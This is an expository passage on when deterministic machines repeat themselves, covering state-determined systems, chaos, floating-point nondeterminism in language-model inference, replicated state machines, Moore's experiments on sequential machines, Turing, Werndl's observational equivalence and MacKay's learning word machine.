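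The dictionary's phrase about uniformity is less convincing now because it covers two claims. A machine with feedback does not do the same thing everywhere, but if it is deterministic it does the same thing whenever everything is the same. This distinction does not affect Mays's real point, which was about private life. The 1943 method deliberately leaves out the inside of an object, and Mays thought the inside was what mattered, so matching outputs could never have satisfied him. He observed that a man who finds the Derby winner by sticking a pin into the racing page has the right answer but has exercised no judgement. Yet having a private life does not prevent repetition either. Nothing Mays argued rules out that a clerk who daydreams over his adding would have the same daydream again if everything in and around him were put back as it was.

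## When identical inputs produce identical behaviour

A deterministic machine must repeat itself if its internal state and everything that reaches it from outside are identical each time. Sending it the same signal is not enough to guarantee this. For example, one tug on a bathroom light's pull cord turns the light on, and an identical second tug turns it off.

The principle behind the proof was familiar long before MacKay's paper. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cyberneticist, made it the starting point of his book *Design for a Brain*. Ashby wrote that a machine in given conditions and a given internal state "always goes to a particular state", and he described this idea as "much more than a century old" (quoted in Berrisford, 2016, *Determinism (and hysteresis)*).

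### The proof

Suppose that a machine works in steps, as a digital computer does. Write *s*ₜ for its internal state at step *t*, *x*ₜ for its input and *y*ₜ for its output. Two functions then describe the machine completely:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

*y*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

The function *f* gives the next state and *g* gives the output. A function has exactly one value for each combination of arguments, so this description leaves no room for chance. Although most mechanisms move smoothly rather than in steps, Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that small enough steps can approximate a smooth change to any desired accuracy.

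If two machines have the same *f* and *g*, start in the same state and receive the same sequence of inputs, their states and outputs will match at every step. Whenever their states are equal at a given step, *f* has the same arguments in both machines, because their inputs are equal too, and so it gives the same next state. Since their states are equal at step 0, they are equal at every later step. At each step *g* also has the same arguments in both machines, so their outputs match as well.

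This argument by induction justifies MacKay's "at all times". It holds however complicated the machine is, and whether or not anyone could predict what it will do. It also applies to a single machine run twice, provided that it starts from exactly the same state both times.

### One signal, two outputs

The proof works only if the states are equal at the start. A machine with one button and two internal states, A and B, is enough to show why.

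| State before the press | Output | State after the press |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B |
| B | 0 | A |

If the machine starts in A, four presses give 1, 0, 1, 0. The output changes each time although the signal is the same and the table contains nothing random. If a second copy starts in B, the same four presses give 0, 1, 0, 1. The two copies never agree, so they would fail MacKay's test although their design is deterministic. Two thermostats off the same production line can fail it too.

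One extra press on the second copy moves it to A. From then on, the two machines behave identically when given the same inputs, even though one has been pressed an extra time. The past affects a deterministic machine only through the state it has left behind. Principia Cybernetica Web's *State-Determined System* includes this in its definition, in which the initial state fixes the path that follows "regardless of the way in which the initial state came into being".

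An observer who cannot see a machine's state can sometimes use its history to predict what it will do. If the observer knows that the two-state machine started in A and has counted the presses, they can predict the next output, because odd-numbered presses give 1 and even-numbered presses give 0. Ashby (1947) observed that if a system's listed variables do not determine what it does next, an experimenter will either find it chaotic or have to refer to its past. The two-state machine is such a system if the button is its only listed variable.

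### The pendulum that contradicted itself

Ashby's 1956 book uses a pendulum 40 centimetres long to examine how anyone can know that they have listed the whole internal state. An experimenter draws the pendulum 30° to one side, releases it and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and then −24°, on the far side, so 10° appears to lead to −24°. To check, the experimenter releases the pendulum from 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. Ashby wrote that the system "is contradicting itself", since 10° led to −24° in the first trial and to 3° in the second.

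The contradiction disappears once the list of variables includes angular velocity. On the long swing the pendulum is already moving fast when it passes 10°, whereas in the check it starts from rest. Angle and angular velocity together determine their own next values, so each state has a single successor, as Ashby requires of a determinate machine. Adding the mass of the bob instead would not have removed the contradiction. For Ashby, a system is therefore a list of variables rather than a physical object, and much of an experimenter's work is changing the list until the results stop conflicting. He gave the example of the discovery of vitamins. Rats on apparently equivalent diets fared inconsistently until Gowland Hopkins identified what the diets lacked.

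Repetition is difficult to use as evidence if experimenters may keep adding variables until the conflict goes away, because it is then hard to see what could ever count against determinism. Ashby said frankly that every determinate system has single successors because science refuses to study the other kind, and that "it is we who decide, ultimately, what we will accept as 'machine-like'".

Some additions are plainly empty. An experimenter could add the date and time to the list, and then no state would ever recur, so nobody could catch the machine doing two different things from the same state. That would save a roulette wheel as easily as a clock. MacKay's use of two machines is an improvement here, because the date is the same for both, and if they disagree the date cannot be the reason. The experimenter might still say that one machine stood on the left and the other on the right. That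 is a real explanation if there was a draught on the left and the machines are sensitive to draughts, and an empty one if nobody can say why the position should matter. (Ashby also allowed for cases in which no such variable turns up. Someone who studies a roulette wheel can record the probability of red instead of the colour, and that probability may be perfectly steady.)

### Trivial and non-trivial machines

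Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who worked with Ashby at the Biological Computer Laboratory, thought that people had taken too simple a kind of machine as their model. In his collected essays, von Foerster (2003) defines a *trivial* machine as one that always gives the same output for the same input. A machine that adds 2 will turn 5 into 7 even after a million years on a shelf. He insisted that a *non-trivial* machine is also deterministic, but its internal states change as it works, so an input that produced one output today may produce another tomorrow.

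He said people want trivial machines and pay to keep them that way. A car should start whenever the driver turns the key. When it doesn't, perhaps because the tank is empty, it reveals "its true nature of being a non-trivial machine", and the owner sends for a mechanic. He thought schools made children predictable in a similar way. A pupil who says Napoleon was born in 1769 is marked right, but one who says "seven years before the Declaration of Independence" gets no marks, even though the year is the same.

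A machine with internal states can be much more complex than one without them. Von Foerster described a trivial machine that replaces each of four letters with another, A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. Anyone can discover its rule in four trials, one for each letter. He recalled that Ashby built a small device with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, and gave it to graduate students to work out overnight. Von Foerster found them still working after midnight and told them to give up, but they were sure they had almost solved it. They were still there at six in the morning.

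A machine with four states and four inputs is hard to work out from the outside because it could have so many different tables. There are sixteen combinations of state and input, and for each one the table specifies one of four outputs and one of four next states, which gives sixteen possible entries. There are therefore 16¹⁶ possible tables, or about 18 billion billion, and checking a million of them every second would take more than 580,000 years. Somebody who could see the internal state and set it at will would need only sixteen trials. How much anyone can infer from the outputs alone is a further problem.

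Von Foerster overstated the case when he called non-trivial machines unpredictable "for all practical reasons". The two-state machine with its button is non-trivial by his definition, yet a child could predict it. Ashby's device is unpredictable because it combines many possible tables with a hidden state, so "unpredictable" describes what the students knew as much as it describes the device.

Two copies of a non-trivial machine can still behave identically. Fischer (2014) gives the Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, as a real example of a non-trivial machine. Its rotors moved as the operator typed, so pressing the same key several times in a row lit up different letters. The result looked patternless to an eavesdropper, but the receiving operator could recover the message by typing the coded letters into a second Enigma with the same rotors in the same starting position.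 The cipher was useful only because two machines with the same settings went through the same changes. Fischer denies that such machines account for human spontaneity, which would be a reason to doubt that a hidden state fully explains why people surprise us, but not a reason to expect two Enigmas with the same settings to differ.

### An engine that changes its rule

Charles Babbage had described a more dramatic case in 1837, in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*. He asked his readers to imagine sitting in front of a calculating engine while a wheel showed one number after another, beginning 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. He asked how long they would have to count before they were convinced that the series would continue, a question included in *Babbage's Calculating Engines*, a collection of papers on his machines. He thought some people would be satisfied after a hundred terms.

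In the text on The Victorian Web, the engine keeps counting by ones up to 100,000,001, but the next numbers are 100,010,002, 100,030,003 and 100,060,004. These are larger than ordinary counting would give by 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000, which are 10,000 times 1, 3 and 6. Since 1, 3 and 6 are the running totals of 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, the engine is following a new law and has not broken down.

According to The Victorian Web, Babbage claimed that the new engine he was designing would calculate one algebraic function and then, "at any period previously fixed upon, or contingent on certain events", switch to another. His purpose was to show that a miracle might be an exception that God had provided for from the beginning. He thought that planning such an exception took more knowledge and power than stepping in to interrupt a law.

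Babbage's example fits the proof. Let the internal state be the position *n* in the series. Up to *n* = 100,000,001 the output is *n*. After that it is *n* + 10,000 × *k*(*k* + 1)/2, where *k* is the number of steps past that point. Together these form a single, unchanging function of the state. Ashby later made the same argument in general terms, as the web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* explains. If a system's rule seems to depend on its present state, the system really has a different, unchanging rule that the observer had not yet grasped. Two of Babbage's engines, both starting at 1, would count together for a hundred million terms and then depart from ordinary counting at the same step.

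### How two copies drift apart

Physical copies rarely behave identically. The first reason is that two objects cannot be in the same place. One may stand nearer the radiator or get more vibration from the road, so two machines on one bench have slightly different inputs however carefully an experimenter matches the signals. A living thing has many more inputs. Ashby took an organism's input to be every variable whose change directly affects it, including the conditions in which it lives.

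A small difference in starting state sometimes hardly matters, because some machines settle into the same behaviour anyway. The controller that halves its distance from 20 at each step also halves the distance between two copies of itself. If one starts at 16 and the other at 16.001, they will be only about a millionth apart after ten steps. Von Foerster's example was the square-root key on a calculator. Pressing it repeatedly brings the display towards 1, whatever positive number was entered.

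Other rules magnify differences. One such rule starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and replaces it at each step with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. A second copy starts one millionth higher.

| Step | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.200001 |
| 5 | 0.58542 | 0.58538 |
| 10 | 0.14784 | 0.14875 |
| 15 | 0.00394 | 0.01072 |
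| 20 | 0.82001 | 0.03137 |

The two copies still agree to within a thousandth after ten steps, but after twenty they have no obvious similarity, and any later near-agreement will be temporary.

The timing follows from trigonometry. Any number between 0 and 1 is the square of the sine of some angle, so *x* can be written as sin²θ. Then 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and also the difference between the two copies' angles. The gap between the values of *x* grows less evenly, because a given change of angle changes sin²θ more in some places than in others, but on average it doubles too. Twenty doublings multiply a difference by 1,048,576, which is enough to make a millionth as large as the whole range. Starting the copies a thousand times closer together would add only about ten steps.

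Von Foerster said of such chaotic systems that even someone who believes they have started again from an earlier value will not be able to reproduce the sequence. That belief must be mistaken, because if the starting value and the arithmetic really are the same, the induction proof applies and the sequence comes out the same for ever. In practice, nobody can set a physical quantity to infinitely many decimal places, so two copies of a chaotic machine can behave very differently even though both are deterministic. An experimenter would need other evidence to distinguish them from machines that contain chance.

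### The order of an addition

Digital computers mostly avoid this trouble, because they store numbers as exact patterns of digits that anyone can copy perfectly. But a peculiarity of their arithmetic can introduce small differences.

In ordinary arithmetic the brackets in a sum do not matter, but on most computers (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. These computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. They work in binary, where 0.1 has no exact finite form, just as a third has none in decimal. Adding 0.1 to 0.2 gives a result slightly above 0.3, and the excess survives the second addition. Adding 0.2 to 0.3 happens to round to exactly 0.5, so no excess remains.

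The effect is easier to see in a machine that keeps only three significant digits. Suppose it has to add 4 and 4 to 1,000. If it starts with 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, it rounds the result to 1,000. The second 4 disappears in the same way, so the total is 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Longer sums can produce more totals. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by the engineer Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, includes a test with eight numbers whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

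The same numbers added in the same order always round the same way, so the result can vary only if something changes the order. Timing can do this. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, has many cores working at once. If a programmer lets each core add its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on the order in which the cores finish, which can change from one run to the next. The machine can then go through different states even though the program and the data are the same.

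### A thousand answers about Feynman

Language models led He to look into this. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating a probability for every possible next token. Services usually pick among the likely ones at random. Engineers can turn this off so that the program always takes the most likely token, but users had noticed that the same question often still got different answers.

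He took a large open model, Qwen3-235B, turned off random sampling and gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth and ended just before his birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

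He found that the common explanation, that the cores were finishing in different orders, was wrong, at least for the calculation that produces a model's answers. That calculation usually contains no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. When he multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on a graphics processor, every digit matched.

A server that receives several requests at about the same time processes them together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine their partial totals. Splitting the sum changes how the numbers are grouped for addition, which changes the rounding. The last digits of a user's calculation can therefore depend on how many people are using the service at that moment, although no information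 passes between their requests.

Such a tiny change usually makes no difference, because the most likely token is far more probable than the rest. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the change can reverse their order. The chosen token then becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate everything that follows, and the answers diverge, much as the two copies of 4*x*(1 − *x*) did.

He fixed this by rewriting the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, instead of dividing 1,000 items equally among however many cores are free, the software always cuts them into pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232. With the new operations, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce a thousand short texts in its normal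 mode, 55 seconds in the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. He had done little to optimise the new operations, so these figures probably overstate the slowdown.

The server was already deterministic before the repair, if its input includes all the requests it was handling. Thinking Machines accepted this, but held that the server was not deterministic from the point of view of a single user, for whom the other users are a varying property of the system rather than an "input". Other people's requests are input like any other, however, because they affect the system from outside. A user who sends the same question twice has repeated only the part of the input that they control. The repair stopped other users' requests from affecting the answer.

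### Engineers who depend on agreement

Some engineers design systems that rely on copies behaving identically. A bank may keep an account on three computers so that the account isn't lost if one fails. It can start all three with the same balance and send each the same commands in the same order, instead of constantly copying the balance between them. By the induction proof, all three will have the same balance after each command. Engineers call this design a replicated state machine.

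To behave identically, the computers must carry out the commands in the same order. Suppose an account holds £100 and two commands arrive, one to deposit £10 and one to add 5 per cent interest. A computer that makes the deposit first ends with £115.50, while one that adds the interest first ends with £115. The computers must therefore agree on an order before carrying out any commands, and reaching that agreement is much of the difficulty of building such systems. Designers also have to look for unintended inputs. For example, if a command tells each computer to record the time, their clocks will give slightly different readings. Designers usually solve this by having one computer read the clock and send its reading to the others as part of the command, so that they all receive the same input.

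Equipment such as car brakes uses the same idea on a smaller scale. Two processors of the same design run the same program on the same signals, and a circuit compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the circuit reports a fault and the equipment switches to a safe condition. Comparing two outputs does not show which processor has failed, so a system that has to keep running may use three and go by the majority. None of these arrangements detects a mistake in the program itself, because every copy makes that mistake at the same moment.

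These engineers use MacKay's comparison in reverse. MacKay assumed that his two artefacts were identical, so a disagreement would have meant that the design was not deterministic. The engineers instead assume a deterministic design and conclude from a disagreement that the processors are no longer identical. A disagreement alone is consistent with either conclusion, because the proof shows only that two deterministic machines cannot differ if they start in the same state and receive the same input.

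## What trials on a closed machine can show

An observer who cannot open a machine can judge it only by its inputs and outputs. If she sends the same signals to two sealed machines and they respond differently, either chance played a part or the machines differed in construction, state or input without her noticing. If they respond alike, she still cannot rule out chance, because machines that behave partly at random can give the same responses for a long time.

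### Chance or something unnoticed

When trials disagree, the obvious next step is to look for what differed between them. Ashby described the usual method of changing one thing, holding everything else fixed and comparing the results. People do this in an unfamiliar room when they try the switches to find which one works the light. An observer can use the method without knowing what is inside the machine, because the result "depends only on what the system does, not on why it does it".

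A trial can still miss an influence. In one of Ashby's examples, the next value of a variable *y* is 2*uy* − *z*. If *y* and *z* are both 0, the next value is 0 whatever *u* is, so an experimenter who varies *u* in that state will find no effect. But if *y* is 1 and *z* is still 0, changing *u* from 0 to 1 changes the next value from 0 to 2. Similarly, an observer who raps on the bench, sees nothing happen and rules out vibration may have tested it only in a state where it made no difference.

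A bigger problem is that the observer cannot hold fixed what she cannot see, and may have to use the machine's past to explain its behaviour. Ashby imagined visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes by. He cannot explain this until the friend tells him that a car ran over the dog six months ago. Someone who could examine the trace that the accident left in the dog would not need the story. According to *The Black Box*, an online summary of Ashby's chapter, he concluded that memory is "a name for what the observer cannot see".

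The same hidden state can also make the output look random. If several people who can't see one another use the machine whose single button alternates between 1 and 0, each gets 1s and 0s in no apparent order and may well suspect a random mechanism inside.

### A thousand agreements

Now suppose that two machines agree in every one of 1,000 trials. Let *p* be the probability that they disagree in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the odds in the next. The probability of agreement is 1 − *p* in one trial and (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ in all of them. To find an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, the observer looks for the value of *p* that would give a perfect run only 5 per cent of the time:

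(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The rate of disagreement could therefore still be about 0.3 per cent, or some 260 disagreements a day if the machines made a decision every second. Lower rates are harder to detect. Two machines that disagree on average once in a thousand trials have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 without a difference. For large numbers of trials, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it falls to 0.03 per cent after 10,000 agreements and 0.0003 per cent after a million, but never reaches zero.

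The limit applies to disagreements between the two machines, which are about twice as common as either machine's chance departures from its usual response. If each machine departs independently with probability *q*, and always in the same way, the two disagree when exactly one of them departs, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A limit of 0.3 per cent on disagreements therefore allows each machine to depart about once in 670 trials.

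The calculation also covers only the circumstances that the observer tried. In Horace He's experiment, anyone who stopped reading each of the thousand answers just before Feynman's birthplace would have found them all identical. A chess program that tosses a coin only between equally good moves raises the same problem. Two copies will agree however many times the experimenter sets up a position with one best move.

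### One copy or several

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out what experimenters can learn about a machine from outside it. His machines have finitely many states and are deterministic, so the limits he found do not come from chance. He distinguished a *simple* experiment, on one copy of a machine, from a *multiple* experiment, on several copies that begin in the same state. He proved that, for some machines, experiments can tell any two states apart, but no simple experiment is sure to reveal which state the machine started in.

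A machine with a lamp and two buttons is enough to show how this can happen.

| State | Lamp | State after left button | State after right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark | D | C |
| B | dark | A | C |
| C | dark | D | D |
| D | lit | B | B |

Suppose the machine is in state A and the experimenter, who has the table, wants to find out which state it is in. The lamp is dark, which rules out D. If she presses the left button, the lamp lights, which rules out B. But A and C both lead to D, so nothing she does later can show which of them the machine started in. If she presses the right button instead, the lamp stays dark, which rules out C. But A and B both lead to C, so no later trial can distinguish them.

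With two copies in state A, she can press left on one and right on the other. The first lights and the second stays dark, a combination that only A produces. From B both would stay dark, and from C both would light.

She could get the same result from a single machine if she could return it to its starting state, but that may not be possible with a sealed machine. A trial can change the machine, so someone who sends it the same signal twice may be testing two different states, as happened with the *Stentor* cells that earlier pulses had disturbed. MacKay's use of two copies avoids this problem because each can receive the signal before any trial has changed it.

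MacKay gave his copies the same information, so he lost the advantage of pressing different buttons on each. If one copy starts in A and another in C, pressing left on both lights both lamps and puts both machines in D. Their outputs will match from then on, even though they started in different states. Moore assumed that his copies started in the same state. In practice, whoever builds or resets the machines has to ensure this.

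Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, even a multiple experiment, other machines would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment would expose the difference. If the longest run in the experiment is *k* presses, another machine can behave like the original for *k* presses, counting them, and then do something else. Babbage's engine is a machine of this kind. Another machine could start behaving randomly after press *k*, so agreement up to that point does not prove determinism.

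*A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, by Maguire, Moser and Maguire, proves a similar point without any counting. An observer may put any number of yes-or-no questions to a sealed system, but she must eventually stop and decide whether it would answer every possible question correctly. Suppose she approves one system. Somebody could then build a second system that gives the same answers as the first, except that it gets one question she did not ask wrong. She would ask it the same questions, hear the same answers and wrongly approve it too.

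Maguire and his co-authors think testing can still be useful. An examiner cannot ask a student everything, but well-chosen questions can give good reason to trust the answers the student would have given to the rest. The same is true of trials for determinism. A thousand matching results in cases where two courses of action are nearly equal are better evidence than a thousand repetitions of an easy case.

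Knowing how many states the machines have would also help, because a machine needs states to count presses. If two deterministic machines have at most *n* states each, and some sequence of presses would make them respond differently, then a sequence of fewer than 2*n* presses is enough to do so. That is manageable for the machine with the lamp. But Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, put the number of states of the computer then working at Manchester at about 2^165,000, a number with some 50,000 digits, and nobody could run a test that long.

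### The digits of pi

In the same paper, Turing described a digital computer "with a random element". Its instructions might include throwing a die, or doing something equivalent electronically, and storing the result. Some people said such machines had free will, though Turing said he would not use that phrase. He added that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine whose choices depended on the digits of pi would produce a similar effect.

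Suppose a machine turns left when the next decimal of pi is odd and right when it is even. The decimals begin 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, so it turns left, right, left, left, left, right, right, left, left, left. Someone watching might take these for coin tosses. But a second copy that starts at the same digit will always make the same turns, whereas two machines that toss their own fair coins would agree on twenty turns in a row only about once in a million attempts. MacKay's comparison can therefore give evidence of determinism that watching one machine does not.

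It works only if both copies start at the same place in pi, which is part of their internal state. A copy that starts at the eleventh decimal turns right, left, left, left, left, right, left, right, right, right. It agrees with the first copy on four turns out of ten, about as often as two tossed coins would agree. An observer who did not know that the starting places differed could easily conclude that the design was stochastic.

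Computers usually get numbers of this kind from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence with no pattern that an observer can easily find. A very small generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15. This generator is poor because even and odd numbers alternate, and the sequence returns to 7 after sixteen steps and repeats. Every generator with finite memory must repeat eventually, but a good one uses numbers so much larger that it won't repeat within anyone's lifetime, and a rule that produces no such obvious patterns.

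Anyone who has the rule and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. Two copies of a program will match if they have the same seed, but probably not otherwise. Many programs take the seed from the computer's clock, so two runs differ because of an input the user may not know about.

Turing argued that nobody could ever search enough to conclude that no complete set of laws governs human behaviour. He was answering people who claimed that human beings cannot be machines because there are no such laws. In support, he described a case in which laws certainly existed, a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. He would "defy anyone" to learn enough from these outputs to predict its response to an untried number.

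Turing allowed a thousand years as a reasonable time to learn enough from a machine's replies to predict new ones. At two seconds a reply, that is enough to try about 16 billion numbers, or one in every 630,000 possible numbers. Trying them all would take more than 600 million years. His challenge did not prove that the rule couldn't be found, and someone lucky enough to guess it would need only a few replies to check it.

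MacKay's test requires only repeatability, which is much easier to investigate than the rule a program follows. If the program's reply depends only on the number it receives, an observer can send the same number twice and see the same reply twice within four seconds, without knowing what the next number will produce.

### A coin toss with no chance in it

Turing's remark about pi concerned one trick for imitating chance, but the philosopher of science Charlotte Werndl showed that the problem is much more general. In *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, Werndl (2009) calls a deterministic and a stochastic description observationally equivalent if they allow the same observed values and give every sequence of those values the same probability.

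This can happen only if some different states look the same to the observer, because otherwise each observed value would always be followed by the same next value. Werndl thinks this assumption is usually harmless, since the deterministic systems used in science typically have infinitely many states and scientists can distinguish only finitely many values. The system's states must also have probabilities, because a deterministic rule alone does not determine how likely any sequence of observed values is.

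One of her examples is the baker's system, which treats a square rather as a baker treats dough. At each step it stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. A point at a distance *x* from the left edge, where the square is 1 wide, moves to 2*x*, or to 2*x* − 1 if it was in the right half. The observer sees only which half the point is in. From 0.7 it goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which the observer records as right, left, right, right, left. (A simple fraction like 0.7 soon falls into a repeating pattern, but almost all starting points never do.)

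If we write *x* in binary, each step removes the first digit after the binary point, and the observer reads "left" for a 0 and "right" for a 1. The digits of *x* therefore contain the whole future record. If the point is equally likely to start anywhere in the square, the first digit is 0 half the time, the second is 0 in half of those cases, and so on. The record then has exactly the same probabilities as a series of fair coin tosses, and past readings do not help predict the next one. Werndl points out that the system can describe a particle bouncing between mirrors, and that an observer might naturally care only whether the particle was on the left or the right. She lists several less artificial systems that can also produce independent random outcomes, including the logistic map, of which the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) is a case.

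A better instrument may not help. Werndl proves that for a large class of deterministic systems, any way of sorting the states into two or more observed values, however many there are, leaves at least one value with more than one possible successor. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

- It must be *ergodic*, meaning roughly that states starting in any region spread over all the others, on average over time, in proportion to their size.
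- No region that makes up only part of the whole may return exactly to itself after some fixed number of steps.

Turing's paper describes a simple machine that fails the second condition, a wheel that clicks round through three positions. After three clicks the wheel is back where it started, so someone who can see all three positions can always predict the next one. Werndl also shows that, for several systems used in science, a stochastic description in which the odds depend only on the present outcome gives the same predictions as the deterministic one at every level of precision.

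Conversely, any stochastic process has a deterministic counterpart that produces the same observations. Its state is the complete list of past and future outcomes. At each step the system moves one place along the list, and the observer sees only the current entry. Werndl calls this "a cheat", because the states are made to encode the future. The baker's system shows that some stochastic processes have a deterministic substitute without this device, but she knew of no proof that they all do.

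Her results are about the record of a single system, and comparing two copies can show more. If both copies of the baker's system start at exactly the same point, their readings will always agree, unlike those of two coins. But the experimenter cannot see the positions she has to match. If she merely picks two copies that both read "left", their next readings will agree about half the time, as two coins would. To be sure of twenty agreements, she would have to match twenty binary digits, which means putting both points in the same strip of the square, about a millionth of its width.

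Someone who denies chance can explain any difference between two machines' outputs. If two coins land differently, he can say that each carried its own list of future results and that the lists differed. No sequence of outputs could refute him. His explanation is as empty as adding the date to a machine's state, because he can read the list only after the coins have landed. But showing that chance is at work takes other evidence, such as knowledge of how the machine was built.

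## Purposive machines with chance built in

A builder who installs a die in a machine knows that chance is at work inside it, even though an observer may never be able to show this once the machine is sealed. MacKay thought that a builder could escape determinism in two ways. The first was to add a limited amount of indeterminacy to a deterministic artefact, such as the one in his test. He gave no design for this in 1952, and referred readers to his own 1949 article and Turing's 1950 paper. The second was to start with an artefact that acts more or less at random and gradually organise its behaviour. His example was a machine that prints words.

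### The word-printing machine

The machine is like a large typewriter, but each of its 5,000 keys prints a whole English word. A mechanism punches the keys at random and produces gibberish. If every key is equally likely, the machine will type any particular five-word sentence about once in three billion billion attempts.

MacKay's first improvement was to weight the machine's random choice of words. Before each choice, the machine looks up stored information about which words make sense after the ones it has just printed, and weights the keys to match. If it has printed "eaten my", words for food get more weight, because they are much more likely to make sense next than words for inedible things.

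He called the labour of supplying the weights "prodigious". Even if only the last two words count, there are 25 million possible pairs, each needing 5,000 weights, for a total of 125 billion. He therefore proposed that the machine acquire the weights itself, by a principle he compared to natural selection. After it prints some words, a signal marks them as meaningful or meaningless and raises or lowers the probability that it will print that sequence again.

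MacKay gave no formula, so this example uses a simple one. Suppose that "dinner", "hat" and "Tuesday" are the only candidates after "eaten my", and that each starts with a weight of 1. The machine chooses a word with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total. A success signal doubles the weight of the word just printed, and a failure signal halves it. If the machine prints "Tuesday" and receives a failure signal, the weight of "Tuesday" falls to ½ and the total to 2½. The other two words now each have a probability of 1 ÷ 2½, or 40 per cent. The last column shows what happens if the machine then prints "dinner" and receives a success signal.

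| Word | At the start | After "Tuesday" fails | After "dinner" succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| dinner | 33% | 40% | 57% |
| hat | 33% | 40% | 29% |
| Tuesday | 33% | 20% | 14% |

(Whoever sends the signals will have to make a decision about "hat", since people do talk of eating theirs.)

MacKay thought the simplest source of signals was a person sitting beside the machine, as one might sit with a child. In principle the machine could also extract its own corrections from a large enough supply of English text in a suitable code. If it also took in information about its surroundings, the same method could make its words relevant as well as meaningful. He admitted that an artefact comparable with the human brain, which he credited with 10¹⁰ elements, would be too complex to be practical. He thought it would be much simpler to organise the machine's activity below the level of words, using a smaller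 number of basic symbols. In his 1950 talk, he had put the idea more generally, representing what a signal means to an artefact as a "probability-spectrum" over the responses the artefact might make.

Two copies of the word machine will soon fail MacKay's test. If both start with equal weights but one prints "Tuesday" and the other "dinner", the teacher sends a failure signal to the first and a success signal to the second. Their weights then differ too, so a chance difference in output has changed their internal states. The experimenter cannot go on giving the copies identical information, because the right signal depends on what each has printed. The copies are least alike early in training, when neither makes much sense, but with more training both will come to favour words for food.

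The success signals organise the machine's behaviour, and chance only supplies the words it tries. A machine that tried the words in a fixed order could learn from the same signals. Once it had good weights, its builder could make it always print the word with the greatest weight, much as engineers can turn off random sampling in a language model. It would then repeat itself and still make sense, although it would always name dinner as the thing eaten. The variety matters because MacKay wanted an imaginative artefact.

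### Where the variation came from

Turing also thought it "probably wise" to include a random element in a machine that learns. He imagined educating a "child machine" with punishments, which make the events that led up to them less likely to happen again, and rewards, which make such events more likely. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher, and thought searching at random had advantages over searching systematically.

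Turing gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and count upwards, or pick numbers at random, which saves keeping track of what one has tried. Turing admitted that a random searcher may try the same number twice, but said that this hardly matters if there are several solutions. A systematic searcher may have to get through an enormous block of numbers with no solutions.

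The example happens to favour the systematic method. The only solution is 81, whose digits add up to 9, and 9 × 9 = 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while picking at random from the 149 candidates takes 149 tries on average.

Random search does better than systematic search when there are many solutions but a systematic search reaches them late. If there are 1,000 candidates and only the last hundred work, counting upwards takes 901 tries and picking at random takes ten on average. Turing thought learning was more like this, because a teacher would probably accept many different forms of behaviour. He added that evolution also searches at random, and that nobody could keep track of all the genetic combinations it had already tried. But the advantage comes from jumping about among the candidates, which does not require real chance, so a machine that took its numbers from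 the digits of pi would do just as well.

Ashby's *homeostat*, a machine built to keep itself stable, got its variation from a book. Each of its four units had a magnet that was supposed to stay near the centre of its range, and 32 settings controlled how the units affected one another. With some settings the magnets returned to the centre after a disturbance, and with others they moved further away. According to the website Strix Research, Ashby replaced settings made by hand with four stepping switches of 25 positions each, which gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The switches moved only when a magnet strayed too far, so the homeostat kept changing its own connections until it found a combination that brought the magnets back.

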